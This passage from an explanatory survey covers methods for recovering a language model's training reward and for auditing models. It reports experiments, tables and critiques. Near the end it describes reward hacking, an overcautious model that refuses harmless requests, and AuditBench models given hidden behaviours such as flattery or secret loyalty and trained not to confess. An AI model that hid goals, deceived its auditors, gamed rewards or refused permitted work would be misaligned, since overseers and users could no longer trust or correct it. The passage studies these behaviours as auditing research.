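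An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Positive scores count as non-toxic:

| Text | Original reward | Reward P | Reward Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Neutral | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Rude | −1 | −5 | 5 |
| Abusive | −5 | −1 | 1 |

Reward P matches the original reward on every label, but a model trained on it would choose the neutral text, which scores only 1 under the original. Reward Q is the original plus 6, so it leads to the same behaviour even though half its labels differ from the original's.

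Figures from another version of the paper show the same gap in real data. On test comments, the 410M reward correctly classified 95.2 per cent of the toxic ones and 74.0 per cent of the others, or about 85 per cent overall. It agreed with the original reward on only 72.0 per cent of comments, although the published breakdown implies that the original was about equally accurate, at about 83 per cent. A reward that labelled every comment non-toxic agreed with the original on 64.2 per cent.

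That useless reward came from a 70M expert whose RLHF had gone badly. The training had hardly changed its toxicity, so the method had little difference between expert and rival to detect.

Joselowitz and colleagues also paraphrased a polite comment about deleting an article. The original reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the recovered 410M reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75 and the recovered 70M reward from 14.29 to 6.62. Both recovered rewards depended on something in the wording that had little effect on the original.

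The evidence on model size is mixed. In the first set of results, the reward recovered from the smaller model was slightly more accurate than the larger model's. In the other set, the smaller model's reward was about 10 percentage points less accurate, because it classified nearly all the non-toxic comments correctly but missed half the toxic ones.

### Training new models on the recovered reward

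Joselowitz and colleagues then repeated RLHF with the recovered reward in place of the original. They measured a toxicity ratio on their own prompts. On a separate set called RealToxicityPrompts, they measured the average toxicity score and the probability of a toxic continuation. Lower is better in every column:

| Model | Training | Toxicity ratio | Mean toxicity | Probability of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
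| 70M | Before RLHF | 0.056 | 0.157 | 12.4% |
| 70M | Original reward | 0.036 | 0.110 | 4.1% |
| 70M | Recovered reward | 0.026 | 0.081 | 3.5% |
| 410M | Before RLHF | 0.068 | 0.255 | 23.7% |
| 410M | Original reward | 0.058 | 0.252 | 23.5% |
| 410M | Recovered reward | 0.063 | 0.265 | 24.7% |

The recovered reward made the 70M model less toxic than the original reward had. That makes it useful, but a faithful copy should have matched the original result. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the new model may have been optimising a slightly different objective. For the 410M model, the recovered reward achieved a little over half of the original improvement on the first measure. On the other two measures, the model ended up slightly more toxic than it was before RLHF.

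Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain why neither checking a reward on a test set nor retraining a model with it is enough. Training on a reward pushes the model towards texts outside the test set. Retraining is expensive, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward.

### Different rewards from identical settings

Joselowitz and colleagues repeated the recovery many times with the same settings. Across runs and stages of training, the 70M reward's accuracy ranged from below 30 per cent to above 80, and the 410M reward's from about 30 to 70. They attribute this variation to non-identifiability, meaning that many rewards explain the same behaviour. That is probably only part of the explanation. Guessing would be right half the time, so a reward with 30 per cent accuracy largely reverses the labels, which suggests the training was also unstable.

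The researchers found their best rewards only after many attempts and saw no pattern in which attempts succeeded. They could identify the best rewards because they had the labels. Someone auditing a model for an unknown goal would not have labels, so the average run is a better guide than the 80.4 per cent to what an auditor could expect.

### Concentrating on the hard pairs

*Learning from Failures*, published in October 2025 by an overlapping group, tries to reduce this ambiguity. Once a reward scores polite texts well above abusive ones, another easy pair adds no information. The researchers therefore concentrate on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, which play much the same role as support vectors.

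Their standard margin loss for a pair is max(0, M − x), with M set to 0.8. A lead of 0.3 costs 0.5, and a lead of 1.5 costs nothing. The failure-aware version adds these steps:

1. Flag every pair whose lead is below a threshold. If toxicity labels are available, also flag any text that the reward misclassifies.
2. Apply the loss to a sample of the flagged pairs again, this time with a larger margin.
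3. Use these pairs to train a separate correction, which is added to the main reward, and penalise the correction's size.
4. Gradually reduce the weight of the extra loss and flag fewer pairs.

The maximum-entropy version replaces the margin with the probability that the expert's text is the preferred one, 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)). When a pair is a failure, this version either gives it more weight or lowers τ, which makes the curve steeper and increases the penalty for ranking the pair wrongly.

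The tests covered four models with up to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each. The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. The last column is a simplified form of Skalse and colleagues' distance between rewards. It removes differences in constant offset and scale, then adds up the differences that remain, so 0 means equivalent scores and 2 means opposite ones.

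| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

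The versions without labels have the two best F1 scores but are further from the original reward than either baseline. The paper's text says they have the smallest distance, but in its table the smallest, 0.628, belongs to a version that was given labels marking which texts were toxic. An auditor would have to guess what the training was about before supplying those labels.

The gains in usefulness are clearer. Of 10,000 human comments, the failure-aware entropy method got 1,001 right that the ordinary method got wrong, and the reverse was true for 457. A 360M model retrained with the failure-aware reward produced toxic outputs about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent with a standard recovered reward and 4 per cent with the original reward.

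The paper also proves that stricter margins on the failures shrink the set of feasible rewards. This result is limited, because any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet a stricter margin if it is scaled up. The theorem therefore rules out small-scale versions of such a reward but not its ranking. If the true reward scores two texts almost equally, forcing their scores apart moves the recovered reward away from the true one. The researchers acknowledge that their method may mistake a genuine near-tie for an error. They report less variation between runs, but in the table's source the distance from the original reward varied more for the versions without labels than for the baselines.

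### A distribution over rewards

Recovering a single reward doesn't show how many others would fit. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards. It assumes that the reward is linear in features taken from the language model's internal representation of a text. The distribution for each weight starts as a bell curve centred on zero. Each pair of texts then shifts probability towards weights that score the expert's text higher. The method processes the data in five rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one.

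With Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds shrank the distribution far more than a single round did, while accuracy on pairs stayed at about 75 per cent. The logarithm of the distribution's volume fell from −196 to −897. The model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, and spread over that many weights, the fall means that the variance of a typical weight dropped by only about 29 per cent.

A narrow distribution can also be misleading, because Bou and colleagues approximate the true distribution by treating the weights as independent. Suppose two features always change together, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, knowing the sum exactly still leaves each with a variance of 0.5, but the approximation would give each a variance near 0. Features from a language model are likely to overlap in this way, so the distribution may be narrowest where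 the reward is still ambiguous.

Retraining gave better evidence that the later rounds helped. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original reward. They also tested the method on helpfulness. The recovered reward ranked about 73 per cent of pairs correctly, and moving to a model with 8 billion parameters improved this very little.

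An auditor can also use the distribution to judge where not to trust the reward. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used the reward's uncertainty to detect the affected texts. This gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. But with a linear reward, uncertainty grows almost automatically as a text's features move away from the average, so the test detects unusual text well whether or not the reward is wrong about it.

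*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers its method as a step towards using Bayesian methods on higher-dimensional problems.

### Using probabilities instead of single texts

Joselowitz and colleagues had each model always write its most probable next word. This hides how strongly RLHF changed the model's preferences. RLHF normally includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) sets out what follows if training reaches the optimum. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

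R(A) − R(B) = β[log(p′(A)/p(A)) − log(p′(B)/p(B))],

where p is an answer's probability before training and p′ its probability afterwards. If both answers start at 10 per cent and end at 30 and 5 per cent, the reward difference is 1.79β. As with the noisy experts discussed earlier, the randomness reveals the strength of the preference. An observer who does not know β can't recover the scale, and a constant added to every answer to one prompt leaves no trace.

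Beigi, Jin and colleagues built a recovery method on this relationship in *IR³* (2026). They showed a network one answer from the trained model and four from the untrained one, and trained it to pick out the trained model's answer. They tested the method with Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals, and the two agreed on 89 to 93 per cent of the top-scoring tenth of answers. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 preferred their answers to the experts' in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

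These matches are much closer than those the 2024 method achieved, although the models, data and networks also differed. The closer matches suggest that much of the earlier ambiguity came from discarding information. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards can still fit, but say they need only one that faithfully explains how training changed the model.

One purpose of recovering a language model's training goals is to find reward hacking, where a model earns high scores in ways its designers did not want. The method splits the recovered reward into a sum of interpretable features and identifies those that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. In a model biased towards long answers, it found 22 such features, including ones for padding and needless repetition. In an overcautious model, penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2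 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds of hacking that nobody has thought of.

### Auditing for an unknown goal

An auditor may have to start without any such examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent using the best of 13 sets of tools, none of which recovers a reward.

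The benchmark cannot be used to check a recovered reward directly, because the researchers implanted the behaviours with example conversations or documents instead of a reward. An auditor could still use Beigi and colleagues' method to look for what changed, if they had access to each model before and after that training. But they would also need prompts that bring the behaviour out, and a secret loyalty is unlikely to show in completions of toxic comments. The three most successful tools in the benchmark all used a second language model to write many varied prompts, whereas with the recovery methods the auditor has to supply them.
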